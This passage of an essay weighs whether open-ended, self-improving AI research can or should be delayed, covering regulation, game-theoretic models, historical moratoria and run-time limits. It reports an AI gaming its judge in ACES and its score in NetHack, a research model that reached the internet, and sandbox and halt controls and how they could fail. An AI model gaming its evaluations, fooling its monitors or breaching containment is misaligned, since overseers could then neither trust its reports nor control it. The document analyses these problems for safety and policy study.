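Hughes and colleagues' argument for joint development concerns the safety of open-ended systems themselves. If safety solutions depend on a system's design, researchers can't finish the safety research first and add the results later.

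Their clearest example is the problem of keeping people informed. Researchers could try to interpret whatever a system discovers, but with current methods that would take a formidable effort in every field it explores. They could instead design the system to teach its users as it goes, but they can't do that without building some version of it. Hughes and colleagues treat such features as minimum requirements. They also warn that safe parts may combine into an unsafe whole, a danger that is hard to study by examining the parts alone.

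The early flaw in Rainbow Teaming supports them, since the team discovered only by running the search that its judge was easy to fool. Another example from *AI Finds A Way* is ACES, a system that invents programming puzzles and sorts them by the skills they require. When it started from only three puzzles, the model writing new ones began adding comments that claimed skills the code didn't use. The model sorting the puzzles relied on these comments, so a collection of simple programs appeared to cover a wide range of skills. The researchers fixed this by showing the sorting model only the code.

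Both faults came from the particular design, but they appeared in small systems and were easy to fix. They also suggest a general lesson, that designers should protect the judge from whatever it is judging. The argument is therefore a good reason to let safety researchers build some open-ended systems, but it doesn't show that they need the most powerful ones. The two lines of research can also advance together at a slower pace.

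### Belrose and Byrnes on waiting

The same disagreement appears in the broader debate about pausing AI. In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that alignment depends on feedback, because researchers have to see how a model misbehaves before they can correct it. A pause would have limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought they could already align fairly well. Belrose also argued that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general AI to study, their theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments achieved very little and spread several misleading ideas.

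Steven Byrnes had already answered this kind of argument in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*. Byrnes agrees that some safety work has to wait until researchers have very advanced AI to work with, but sees no reason to hurry towards that point, since it will come anyway. Byrnes compares reaching it N years sooner to having every safety researcher hibernate for N years.

It would also be a bad time to start, because competitors would be close behind and hiring ten times as many people doesn't make a new idea mature ten times as fast. Researchers might be able to reproduce a dangerous fault without knowing how to fix it, or find that they needed to start again with a different design.

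Part of Belrose's case is weaker now that Anthropic's models have broken into real computer systems, because researchers limited to today's AI would have plenty of misbehaviour to study. But Pachocki's point that major alignment methods grew out of capability research supports the emphasis on feedback. A commenter on Byrnes's essay takes a sensible middle position, suggesting that alignment research would eventually have run out of things to do if machine learning had stopped for fifty years in 2007, but that it was still very far from that limit when Byrnes wrote.

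Delaying only open-endedness research would greatly weaken Belrose's argument, because alignment researchers could still work on the strongest conventional models and would lose feedback only on open-ended systems. That loss would be small if Shah is right that these systems have much the same problems as other AI. If Sheth and colleagues are right that open-ended systems differ in kind, a total halt would return alignment work on them to theory and guesswork.

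Belrose also distinguishes alignment from robustness. A model that tries to do what its users want is aligned even if a trick can fool it, just as a loyal assistant can fall for a fraud. On that view, Rainbow Teaming and the Gandalf experiment mostly teach us about robustness, and losing them would set alignment back less than it seems.

A delay would prevent only the safety research that people would otherwise have done, which may be much less than they could have done. Researchers have been free to study the safety of open-ended systems for years, yet the most important comparison, between an open-ended system and a conventional one of equal ability, remains largely untested.

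Byrnes's argument also changes if only open-endedness research stops. Conventional AI would keep advancing, so the difficult final period could arrive on schedule while the open-ended safety tools were still on hold. Byrnes also thinks early hints about safety can influence which designs developers choose, before they have committed to one. That is a reason to run small open-ended experiments now, even if larger ones wait.

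### What small systems can teach

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed studying control in low-stakes systems before anyone builds dangerous ones. Their most useful proposal is to copy a search partway through and measure how far the copies diverge. It draws on the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's question of whether evolution would produce anything like human intelligence if it ran again.

To score the experiment, researchers could start several separate searches and fork each into a family of copies. Suppose they measure the share of harmful requests that each final system carries out. Let B be the variance between the family averages and W the average variance within a family. Then

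share settled before the fork = B / (B + W)

If all the copies in one family end near 20% and all those in another end near 50%, the share is close to 1. The outcome was largely settled by the fork, so an inspector could have looked for its cause then. If every family ranges from 10% to 60%, the share is close to 0. Chance events after the fork decided the outcome, so an inspection at the fork would have been little help in predicting it. The total spread matters too, because if every copy of every search ended at 20%, the result would have been predictable from the start.

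Forking a run at several different times would show when its outcome becomes settled. For a small system, this would take a modest amount of compute. Five runs as long as the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 steps, each forked into ten copies halfway through, would take 2,200 steps, or about 28 times as many as the original run.

Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest a test of whether a search can avoid dangerous discoveries. A novelty search controlling a robot would have to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. Another experiment would vary a system's incentives and starting conditions to find out which changes reliably steer it. A university group could do any of this in simulation.

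Researchers can learn still more from agents that already exist. For instance, tests of ordinary commercial models revealed the harmful drift in agents that save and reuse their experience. Many questions about those agents remain open, such as whether a repair lasts once an agent starts learning again, and researchers could answer them without a more capable system.

### What only powerful systems could show

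Small systems can give false reassurance. *AI Finds A Way* describes an agent that learned to play the computer game NetHack. Its task was to reach the Oracle, a character deep in a dungeon. The game's scoring program recorded an unprecedented 40% success rate, but the agent had stayed on the first floor and eaten a mould that causes hallucinations. Monsters then appeared to change into other characters at random, and the program recorded a success when one looked like the Oracle.

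Earlier algorithms had trained in the same environment without finding this trick. The researchers suspect their algorithm found it because a language model's judgments about progress guided its exploration, making it a stronger search. A safeguard that holds against every small system may therefore fail against a more capable one, and small experiments can't show when that will happen.

Until somebody builds powerful open-ended systems, nobody will know whether people could keep up with one that made discoveries across many fields, or whether interpretability tools would work on the neural networks it invented. A delay would only postpone this knowledge, as Byrnes would point out. The loss would not be permanent unless a less careful developer built such a system first and people learned the answers from a disaster.

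### What each form of slowdown would lose

| Form of slowdown | Experiments on small, contained systems | Study of existing agents | Lessons from powerful systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on running any open-ended system | Lost | Lost, apart from existing records | Postponed |
| Ban on building new ones | Mostly lost | Kept | Postponed |
| Limit on size or computing power | Kept | Kept | Postponed |
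| Cut in public funding | Partly lost | Partly lost | Mostly kept, but inside companies |
| Tests before release | Kept | Kept | Kept, apart from lessons from public use |

Cutting public funding may be the worst choice for safety, because it would hurt the people who publish safety tools more than those building the most powerful systems. Lu and colleagues worked at a university and a research institute, partly on Canadian public research money, while companies such as Recursive Superintelligence have private investors.

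Gan estimates that ordinary safety work halves the danger in about eight months. As a rough guide, if a delay made that work 10% less productive by removing open-ended tools and experiments, halving the danger would take about nine months. If the work became half as productive, it would take about 16.

Nobody has measured how much safety knowledge would be lost to a delay. For conventional AI, the loss is probably nearer the lower end, because developers would keep most of their methods of finding attacks and most of their automated researchers. It could be much larger for open-ended systems, particularly under a total ban, which would leave researchers with nothing new to test their ideas on.

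## Can one line of research be slowed while the rest goes on?

Much of the appeal of delaying only open-endedness research is that most other AI work could continue. The fourth premise is that somebody can enforce such a delay without the work moving to another country or company, or continuing under another name. That would require a rule that separates open-ended learning from related work, a way to detect violations, and a reason for competitors to comply.

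### Where the line would run

Ordinary reinforcement learning is the field closest to open-ended learning. Laboratories buy training tasks for it from an industry worth about $10 billion, according to *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026). To teach a model about cross-border buyouts, for example, a supplier hires an expert to build a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. Laboratories buy thousands of these environments and train their models in them. People write the tasks, so this isn't open-ended learning.

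Small changes could turn training on purchased environments into open-ended learning, though. Suppose a laboratory buys 1,000 environments and has an agent write ten variations on each. People wrote only 9% of the resulting 11,000 tasks. If a program then gives the model more of whichever tasks the model is learning most from, the laboratory has built roughly the kind of curriculum that trained AdA. Engineers might make both changes just to save money. A regulator could cap the share of machine-written tasks, but the definition of open-endedness gives no basis for choosing the cap.

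A regulator also could not simply forbid models to train on their own output, because that would ban a compression technique with no obvious danger. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* describes a coding model that runs on a laptop. To make it small enough, the company stored the model's numbers at lower precision, which made it less accurate. The company then recovered some of the accuracy by training the compressed model on its own responses, with the full-precision version as teacher.

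AI-assisted research is just as hard to separate. In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, started a project on governing recursive self-improvement. It acknowledged in *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that nobody had agreed on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. In December the project's leader, Krystal Jackson, considered in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. It makes sense to focus on configurations, because the same language model may be harmless as a programmer's assistant and risky when it runs its own experiments overnight.

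The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system improving its own architecture, training process or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, then using the improved version to make further improvements. Here is how three real systems compare with that definition and with open-endedness.

| System | Who chooses the goals and the experiments? | Does it improve AI development? | Does the improved version make the next improvement? |
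|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | People supply the problem and the scoring program | Yes, it cut Gemini's training time by about 1% | Loosely, since a better Gemini can suggest better code |
| OpenAI's automated training of experimental models | People direct the experiments | Yes | Probably, as newer models take over the work |
| Recursive's Eureka Machine, which helped build Flint | People pick the target benchmarks, and the system decides what to try next | Yes, in nearly every part of Flint | Not yet shown, but this is the company's aim |

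OpenAI seems closest to recursive self-improvement. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) cites an employee who says the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models. But that isn't open-ended search. Of the three systems, the Eureka Machine is the most open-ended, while AlphaEvolve combines a search method from open-endedness research with a fixed target. A rule about open-endedness would therefore cover different companies than a rule about self-improvement. People also choose the goals for all three systems, so each company could argue for an exemption.

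A strict definition of recursive self-improvement might cover nobody. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, describes a system called AIDE² that ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successively better versions of itself. The later versions did better on tasks they had not seen and cheated less. But there is no public evidence that they were better at making the next improvement, as a recursive process would require, and people still set the system's goals and tests.

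A loose definition of recursive self-improvement would cover nearly everybody. In a test described in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026), an ordinary user asked a commercial AI to train the largest language model it could. After that single prompt, it trained a small one from scratch, and then improved it on request. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls recursive self-improvement "a broad spectrum of activities" that begins with using AI to speed up calculations on chips (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, would keep the term for systems that modify themselves directly and understand what they are changing. The Darwin Gödel Machine only partly meets that definition, because it can read its own code but not the language model that the code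 runs.

One way around the problem is to use several categories with different rules. Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), an article from July, proposes five.

| What the AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Gives ordinary help with research | No extra restrictions |
| Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolation and stored logs |
| Forms its own hypotheses and changes its own structure | Limits on resources and compulsory outside tests |
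| Does most of the research process | A special licence and continuous audits |
| Improves itself recursively in full | No unsupervised development, and international evaluation of every experiment |

AlphaEvolve would fall in the second category and the Eureka Machine in the third or fourth. Mistakes matter less under this scheme, because a system placed one category too low still faces some restrictions. But the categories depend on how much of the research the AI does, not on whether the search is open-ended, so a regulator who adopted them would no longer be singling out open-endedness research.

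Most of the categories also assume that people can tell whether a human is really in charge. Conitzer attended a working group in October 2026 that tried to list the conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement, and the members found they meant different things by the term. Some systems might need people only to supply hardware or approve each step. Conitzer compares those people to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program, engineers will find it hard to overrule a superhuman AI that argues for its own successor.

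### Who could act, and what they could see

Public funders read proposals before the work starts, so they can spot an open-ended project earlier than most outsiders. They can refuse to fund it, but they can't stop private investors from doing so. The Institute for Security and Technology's project began with an $875,000 grant. Three months earlier, Recursive had raised $650 million, about 740 times as much.

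Conferences review research only after it is done. They could reject papers on certain methods, or require authors to explain how they contained their systems. So far, they have encouraged this research. The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the most prestigious in machine learning, hosted a workshop on recursive self-improvement in 2026, according to the newsletter The Attack Surface. Researchers it interviewed said that academics discuss the idea less often and more sceptically than the leading companies do. Companies can also publish without conferences, as Recursive did when it put its main results on its own website.

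AI companies can see everything that happens on their own computers, and they have some influence over outsiders who use their models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it included hidden safeguards that make the model less useful for certain work on building AI. Anthropic estimated that these would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research.

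Safeguards like these can reach a small group that no government has heard of. But a provider that sees only programming questions may find it hard to tell an alignment researcher from someone trying to evolve a better AI. Users can also switch to a model that runs on their own machines, such as Flint. Recursive has published Flint's weights under a licence that lets anyone adapt the model.

Governments have more power than any of these groups. According to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026), the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026. Governments can also monitor computing power. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, points out that advanced AI depends on huge numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which gives regulators leverage.

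That leverage is much weaker against open-endedness research, because the experiments can be tiny. A modern data-centre chip performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a five-minute NanoChat run on one takes about 3 × 10^17. A laboratory could do more than 300 million of these runs with the computation of a single training run of 10^26 operations. Most Claude models released in 2026 needed less than 10^26, according to Anthropic's chief architect. An inspector who counted chips might notice a company doing millions of small experiments, but couldn't tell whether they were open-ended.

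To find out whether a company was breaking a rule, inspectors would need to see its code and logs. Companies guard both closely, and the evidence that would best settle the question is often what competitors would most like to have. Even METR, with staff inside Anthropic, could not publish its most useful evidence. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic had commissioned METR's assessment and withheld this evidence, saying it might help other companies develop similar techniques. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it also had a reason to appear to be making fast progress.

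Inspectors also need the power to punish. Amodei has compared METR's monitoring of Anthropic to the regulation of banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But* Who *Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators matter only because the government can impose serious penalties, and that the AI industry can't be trusted to restrain itself.

Employees may be the best-placed observers, since they know what their colleagues are running. Many seem willing to speak up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement on pacing in July 2026. Legal protection for whistleblowers would cost much less than inspecting every server. Such protection would work less well at a company whose staff had joined to build self-improving AI.

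### A company founded to do it

Recursive Superintelligence is such a company. It came out of secrecy in May 2026 with $650 million in funding and a valuation of $4.65 billion, when it was four months old and had fewer than 30 employees and no product. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) lists its eight founders, who include Clune, Rocktäschel, Socher and former researchers from Meta and OpenAI. Alphabet's venture fund GV and the investor Greycroft led the round, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD took part.

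Recursive Superintelligence planned to have its AI improve its own code through "an open-ended process of automated scientific discovery", according to SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026). It also promised guardrails against risky output. By October it had released Flint, which Constantin's *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* (2026) describes as the company's first step towards self-improving superintelligence.

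The founders moved their research from universities and large companies to a start-up, though no regulation pushed them to. The company already has offices in San Francisco and London, so restrictions in one country might just move the work to the other. Conitzer lists three more young companies that work on recursive self-improvement: Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. A delay that halved the danger of the delayed work but doubled the danger of the work that moved would lower total risk only if less than a third of the work moved. At exactly a third, the total would be ⅔ × ½ + ⅓ × 2 = 1, the same as with no delay. A few well-funded companies could easily do more than a third of the work that matters.

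### Clune's reasons for continuing

Clune gives three reasons for building self-improving AI, and says that the decision has caused many sleepless nights. The first is that Clune thinks artificial superintelligence could cure all diseases, create abundance, provide nearly free personal education and supply what people need without destroying ecosystems. People would die if those benefits were delayed. Amodei illustrates this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) with the death of his father from a disease that became curable a few years later.

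This is a strong reason to build the technology eventually but a weaker reason to build it now, because a delay would postpone the benefits, while a catastrophe could eliminate them. The people who would die during the delay still count against it, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much safer it would make the technology. Amodei's essay emphasizes cures but still argues that AI companies must slow down.

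Clune's third reason is that open-ended methods can find weaknesses in AI models, as Rainbow Teaming did. But safety researchers could keep using these methods under a delay that exempted small, contained experiments.

Clune believes that humanity will inevitably make self-improving AI, and that people who care about safety should therefore be the ones working on it. If he is right, careful researchers who accepted a delay would only leave the work to careless ones.

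Recent events support the claim. Investors put $650 million into a company with no product, and METR found AI already speeding up research at a much larger one. But Anthropic itself, through its Anthropic Institute, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for, in a passage that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted.

Even if self-improving AI is inevitable, its date isn't fixed, and an extra year would still help alignment researchers prepare. Clune would have to show that Recursive doesn't bring the date forward, or that the safety it adds is worth the lost time, and neither is obvious. The company has hired some of the field's best researchers and given them hundreds of millions of dollars, so it will probably speed up progress, as its investors presumably expect.

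Clune could reply that careful researchers have to be near the front of the field to influence anyone. Major AI companies have often justified their own work in the same way, and each new entrant gives the others another reason to hurry. The strongest version of the inevitability claim, that ordinary AI-assisted research will lead to self-improvement anyway, also weakens the case for open-ended methods, because the world wouldn't need another route to it.

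### The game of the flammable house

Whether competitors would keep to a delay depends on what each gains by breaking it. Conitzer models two players, either companies or countries, who each decide whether to start a process of recursive self-improvement. Starting it brings a benefit of 1 to the player who does so. Each process also causes expected damage of r to both players. If the damage from two processes adds up, a player's payoffs are:

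| | The rival starts | The rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| You start | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| You wait | −r | 0 |

Starting changes a player's payoff by 1 − r whatever the rival does, so both players start if r is below 1. Each then gets 1 − 2r. If r is below ½, this is positive, and both do better than if both had waited. If r is between ½ and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. At r = ¾, for example, each player gets −½, although each would have got 0 if both had waited. If r is above 1, starting lowers a player's own payoff, so neither has a reason to start.

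The damage might not add up. Perhaps recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second process then adds no risk, and the payoffs become:

| | The rival starts | The rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| You start | 1 − r | 1 − r |
| You wait | −r | 0 |

If r is above 1, each player now does best to wait if the rival waits and to start if the rival starts. Economists call this kind of game a stag hunt. Conitzer compares the players to neighbours in a duplex that may be built from extremely flammable material. Both like candles, and a single candle could burn down the house. Neither would light one if the other didn't. But if one neighbour is already lighting candles, the house is at risk anyway, so the other might as well enjoy some too.

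In this version, everything depends on what the players expect of each other. Let p be the chance that the rival starts. Starting gives you 1 − r, and waiting gives you −pr on average, so it is better to start only if

p > 1 − 1/r

If r is 1.5, a one-in-three chance that the rival will start is enough to make you start too. If r is 10, you need to be more than 90% sure. Someone who thinks the damage could be enormous therefore needs to be nearly certain that others will go ahead before starting, and Clune's claim of inevitability means that p is close to 1. A company that announces this belief raises everyone else's estimate of p.

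Carlsmith also worries that if everyone expects everyone else to defect, the expectation can be self-fulfilling. In one of Carlsmith's examples, there is a 50% chance of human extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is rushing, it makes sense to rush as well. If the rival isn't, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk.

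Rushing alone would be justified only if you had a very low opinion of the rival. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a world led by your country 1, a world led by the rival v, and a shared world the average of the last two. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5, and going slowly together is worth 0.45 × (1 + v). Rushing is better only if v is below about 0.11, meaning you consider the rival's world less than a ninth as good as your own.

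These games give more reason for hope than the usual talk of an arms race, but they simplify a great deal. Conitzer thinks a second process probably adds some damage, but less than the first. If it adds half as much, the players still face a stag hunt when r is between 1 and 2, and above 2 each does best to wait whatever the rival does. Real companies also disagree about r. Carlsmith notes that a player who doesn't believe in the danger will rush regardless, and won't want an agreement either.

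There are signs of such a disagreement. Parekh reported that in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. Nvidia is an investor in Recursive.

Open-endedness research also differs from the button in Conitzer's game because a company that gives it up can still pursue the same capability by conventional methods. The company therefore loses less by waiting, which should make restraint easier to agree on. But the less it loses, the more likely conventional methods are to bring the danger anyway.

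### When researchers have held back

Scientists have sometimes stopped one kind of experiment while their field carried on. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in which they asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally carry. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

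As far as anyone knows, scientists observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made these rules a condition of its grants in 1976.

Several things made this easier. The letter named specific experiments, so scientists could usually tell whether they were about to do one. Few laboratories had the skills, and some of the people who did had signed the letter. The moratorium lasted only about seven months, and the letter included a call for the meeting that ended it. No company yet had a product at stake. When laboratories later raced to clone the gene for insulin, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified.

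Open-endedness research has few of these advantages. Advocates of a delay could name specific experiments, such as letting a system rewrite its own training process without human review, and this would probably work better than trying to define open-endedness. But thousands of people have the necessary skills, and some of the best have started a company.

In October 2014 the White House paused some virus research by stopping new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It also asked scientists who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a review of each risky proposal.

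The pause had force because so much American virology depends on federal grants. It did not bind privately funded laboratories or other countries. Its wording also caused disputes, because somebody had to decide what researchers could "reasonably" expect. In 2016 NIH officials asked EcoHealth Alliance, a research charity, about its plans for experiments with modified bat coronaviruses in Wuhan. They accepted that the pause did not apply, provided the work stopped if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Scientists and politicians were still arguing about that decision years later. A similar limit would be harder to set for open-endedness research, because nobody has a measure of how open-ended a system is that is comparable to a virus's growth rate.

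AI companies have also tried restraint without a ban. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, argued that people can currently learn a lot about a model's intentions from the reasoning it writes out, and that new training methods could destroy this advantage. The paper asked developers to measure how readable the reasoning was and to consider this when deciding how to train and release models.

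The appeal was easy to accept because readable reasoning helps the companies, and keeping it didn't at first require them to give up any capability. But Pachocki, one of the paper's co-authors, and Anthropic, in its system card for Mythos 5, have both reported that the advantage is shrinking. A norm with no agreed measurement and no penalty can weaken even when everyone involved says they support it.

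### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused work twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed after tightening its containment.

In the August pause, one line of work stopped while the rest went on. A company can do this easily because it knows which jobs are running and can decide which ones count, without a definition that would hold up in court. Both pauses were also short, and in September OpenAI had a specific fault to fix. A delay until alignment catches up would be neither short nor tied to a specific fault.

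Anthropic has delayed training its next model while continuing other research. Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and Lotz (2026) reported it on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay affects pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from raw text, and lasts at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic planned the delay and was not responding to an incident.

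Lifland and the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of six weeks, though they think their model slightly underestimates the delay. The effect is small because the researchers keep looking for better methods in the meantime. Gould and Bostock (2026) find something similar for waiting periods in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, because research continues with the best model already in use.

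The estimate is a reason to doubt that selective delays in general gain much time. If stopping open-endedness research for a year had the same proportional effect, dangerous capabilities would arrive about three weeks later. The real effect could be smaller, because pretraining is central to building a model, while open-ended search still plays a minor part. It could be much larger if Clune is right that open-ended methods will eventually produce a sudden jump. A few weeks might still be useful if safety researchers used them well, and Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment.

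Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). That might encourage other companies to try similar delays. But a delay that costs a company almost nothing is weak evidence of how it would act if delaying became expensive.

### Alone or together

Carlsmith separates restraint that one developer can practise alone from restraint that several practise together. A company ahead of its rivals can "burn" its lead by spending the time on safety, but it gains only as much time as it was ahead. It can also drop out of the race and publish safety research instead, perhaps because it refuses to be the one that causes a disaster, even if somebody else probably will. That refusal is a direct answer to Clune's argument from inevitability, though it rests on a moral view about responsibility and may not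 change what happens.

Collective restraint can achieve more, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about national regulation. Governments exist partly to solve problems that private companies won't solve by themselves. It seems reasonable to require an AI company that puts everyone's lives at risk to make a safety case at least as detailed as a nuclear power station's. Such regulation could slow both Recursive and OpenAI, and would remove much of the incentive to move work from one American company to another.

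It is much harder to stop work from moving abroad. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but this is hard outside the borders of a sovereign state. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require international coordination. Countries can cooperate on dangerous technology, as they did in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty bans weapons few governments wanted to admit to having, whereas many governments are proud of their AI research.

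Carlsmith also worries that international restraint would concentrate power in whoever enforced it. A delay limited to open-endedness research would leave most of the industry alone, but enforcing it could still require more intrusion than a general limit on computing power. Inspectors can count chips from outside a laboratory, but they would have to read the researchers' code to tell an open-ended experiment from an ordinary one.

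## Would limits on how these systems are run do the same work as a delay?

To enforce a delay, inspectors have to decide which experiments count as open-ended. Laboratories could instead let the research continue and restrict how they run any system that keeps changing, whether or not it counts as open-ended. Some of these limits shape the search, and others govern when a company may deploy a new model.

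### Novelty budgets

Sheth and colleagues suggest giving an open-ended system a novelty or complexity budget, which caps how far each output may differ from the last or how complicated it may become. The aim is to keep outputs simple enough for people to check.

Suppose a system keeps redesigning a robot's control software, and its reviewers have 40 hours a week. Each new version takes four hours to set up, plus time that grows with the square of the number of changed components, d, because changed components can interfere with one another:

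hours per version = 4 + d²/4

If no version may go ahead without a review, the budget determines how fast the design can change.

| Components each version may change | Hours to review it | Versions per week | Components changed per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 20 |
| 8 | 20 | 2 | 16 |
| 16 | 68 | 0.6 | 9 |

Without a limit, the system might produce ten versions a week with 16 changes each, 160 in all, and the reviewers could check only about one version in 17. A budget of four changes per version would let them check everything, but the design would change an eighth as fast. A budget of two would slow discovery further, because the reviewers would spend most of their time on setup. Doubling the number of reviewers would double the speed.

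Limiting the number of changes per step might prevent some discoveries altogether. If an improvement needs ten changes together and every partial version performs worse, a search that keeps only improvements will never find it with a limit of four changes per step. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive keeps working versions that score worse than their parents, so a similar search could reach the improvement in three approved steps, provided the partial versions run.

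A budget also limits the size of a change, which is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Deleting a permission check might alter only one component. Fifty successive versions, each within a budget of four components, can also change 200 components in total, so designers would need to limit how much the system can differ from a fixed version that people understand well.

The budget could also be based on the definition of open-endedness. The system could release an output only if observers who had seen everything so far could predict it with a loss below some limit. In the earlier example where the loss on the next output is always 1, a limit of 50 would never take effect. In the example where the system changes faster than its observers learn, the same limit would stop the run after the 99th output. In that case, the budget would delay that one system, starting when people began to lose track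 of it.

### Staying close to safe behaviour

Another option is to confine the search to behaviour close to what people already know is safe. Sheth and colleagues borrow the idea from research on robots that must learn without damaging themselves. A robot that walks safely at one metre per second might try 1.1 but not 3. Engineers can sometimes calculate which states a machine could reach and rule out actions that lead to bad ones. For text or code, Sheth and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge novelty and risk, but its judgement gives a much weaker guarantee.

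The system can't discover much unless the safe region grows. If each successful trial extends it by 0.1 metres per second, the robot can reach 3 metres per second in 20 steps. Small steps work when danger rises gradually enough for somebody to notice. Shao and colleagues' customer service agent would have passed many such trials before its sudden decline.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a test of how well a search can avoid dangerous areas. Researchers would divide possible discoveries into a grid, as Rainbow Teaming did with attacks, and list which cells they wanted and which they didn't. The search would have to find excellent solutions for the wanted cells without ever finding a good one for the unwanted cells. Nobody knows how much this restriction would hinder the search. As with POET's courses, nobody can predict which discoveries will lead to others, so a forbidden cell may lie on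 the route to a valuable one.

### Choosing what feeds the next round

People could also choose which outputs the system builds on, as fox breeders did with each generation. Ecoffet and colleagues cite early experiments in which human choices made novelty search more efficient, so this limit need not slow discovery. But it can take far too much human time at scale. A person who spent a minute judging each of FunSearch's roughly one million iterations would need more than eight working years.

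A model of human judgement is much cheaper than asking people. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses such a model to decide which tasks an AI agent should practise next. The system first measures learning progress, or how quickly the agent's success rate on each task is changing, and favours the tasks where it is changing fastest. A language model then uses what the agent can already do to predict which other tasks people would find interesting. The system multiplies the sampling weight of tasks predicted to be boring by 0.001.

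The researchers tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 extremely hard ones. The boring tasks were repeats, such as collecting four pieces of wood instead of one. If the agent were learning equally fast on all the interesting and boring tasks, it would spend 14% of its time on the interesting ones without the language model and over 99% with it. OMNI learned better than systems that chose tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

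Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge which tasks are interesting because hand-written measures of novelty get gamed. An agent rewarded for being different may produce endless trivial variations. Zhang and colleagues wanted faster learning, not safety, but a designer could also use the same kind of model to judge which tasks are acceptable.

A penalty of 0.001 would then be too weak. If 10 of 100 otherwise equally weighted tasks were dangerous, the system would still pick a dangerous one about 11 times in 100,000 draws. Setting their weight to zero would leave only the dangerous tasks that the model misjudged, but there could be many of those. Sheth and colleagues warn that a model's sense of what is interesting may not match human values. An automated judge would also need protection from the system it judges, as ACES did.

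### Walls around the run

A sandbox restricts what a system can reach, but not what it can invent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a three-stage scheme. Models stay in sandboxes during research, undergo alignment tests and close monitoring when staff begin to use them, and get further safeguards against misuse when the public does. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026), training runs have no internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Research jobs stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model could still send a file in that time, so the order can limit a breach but can't undo it.

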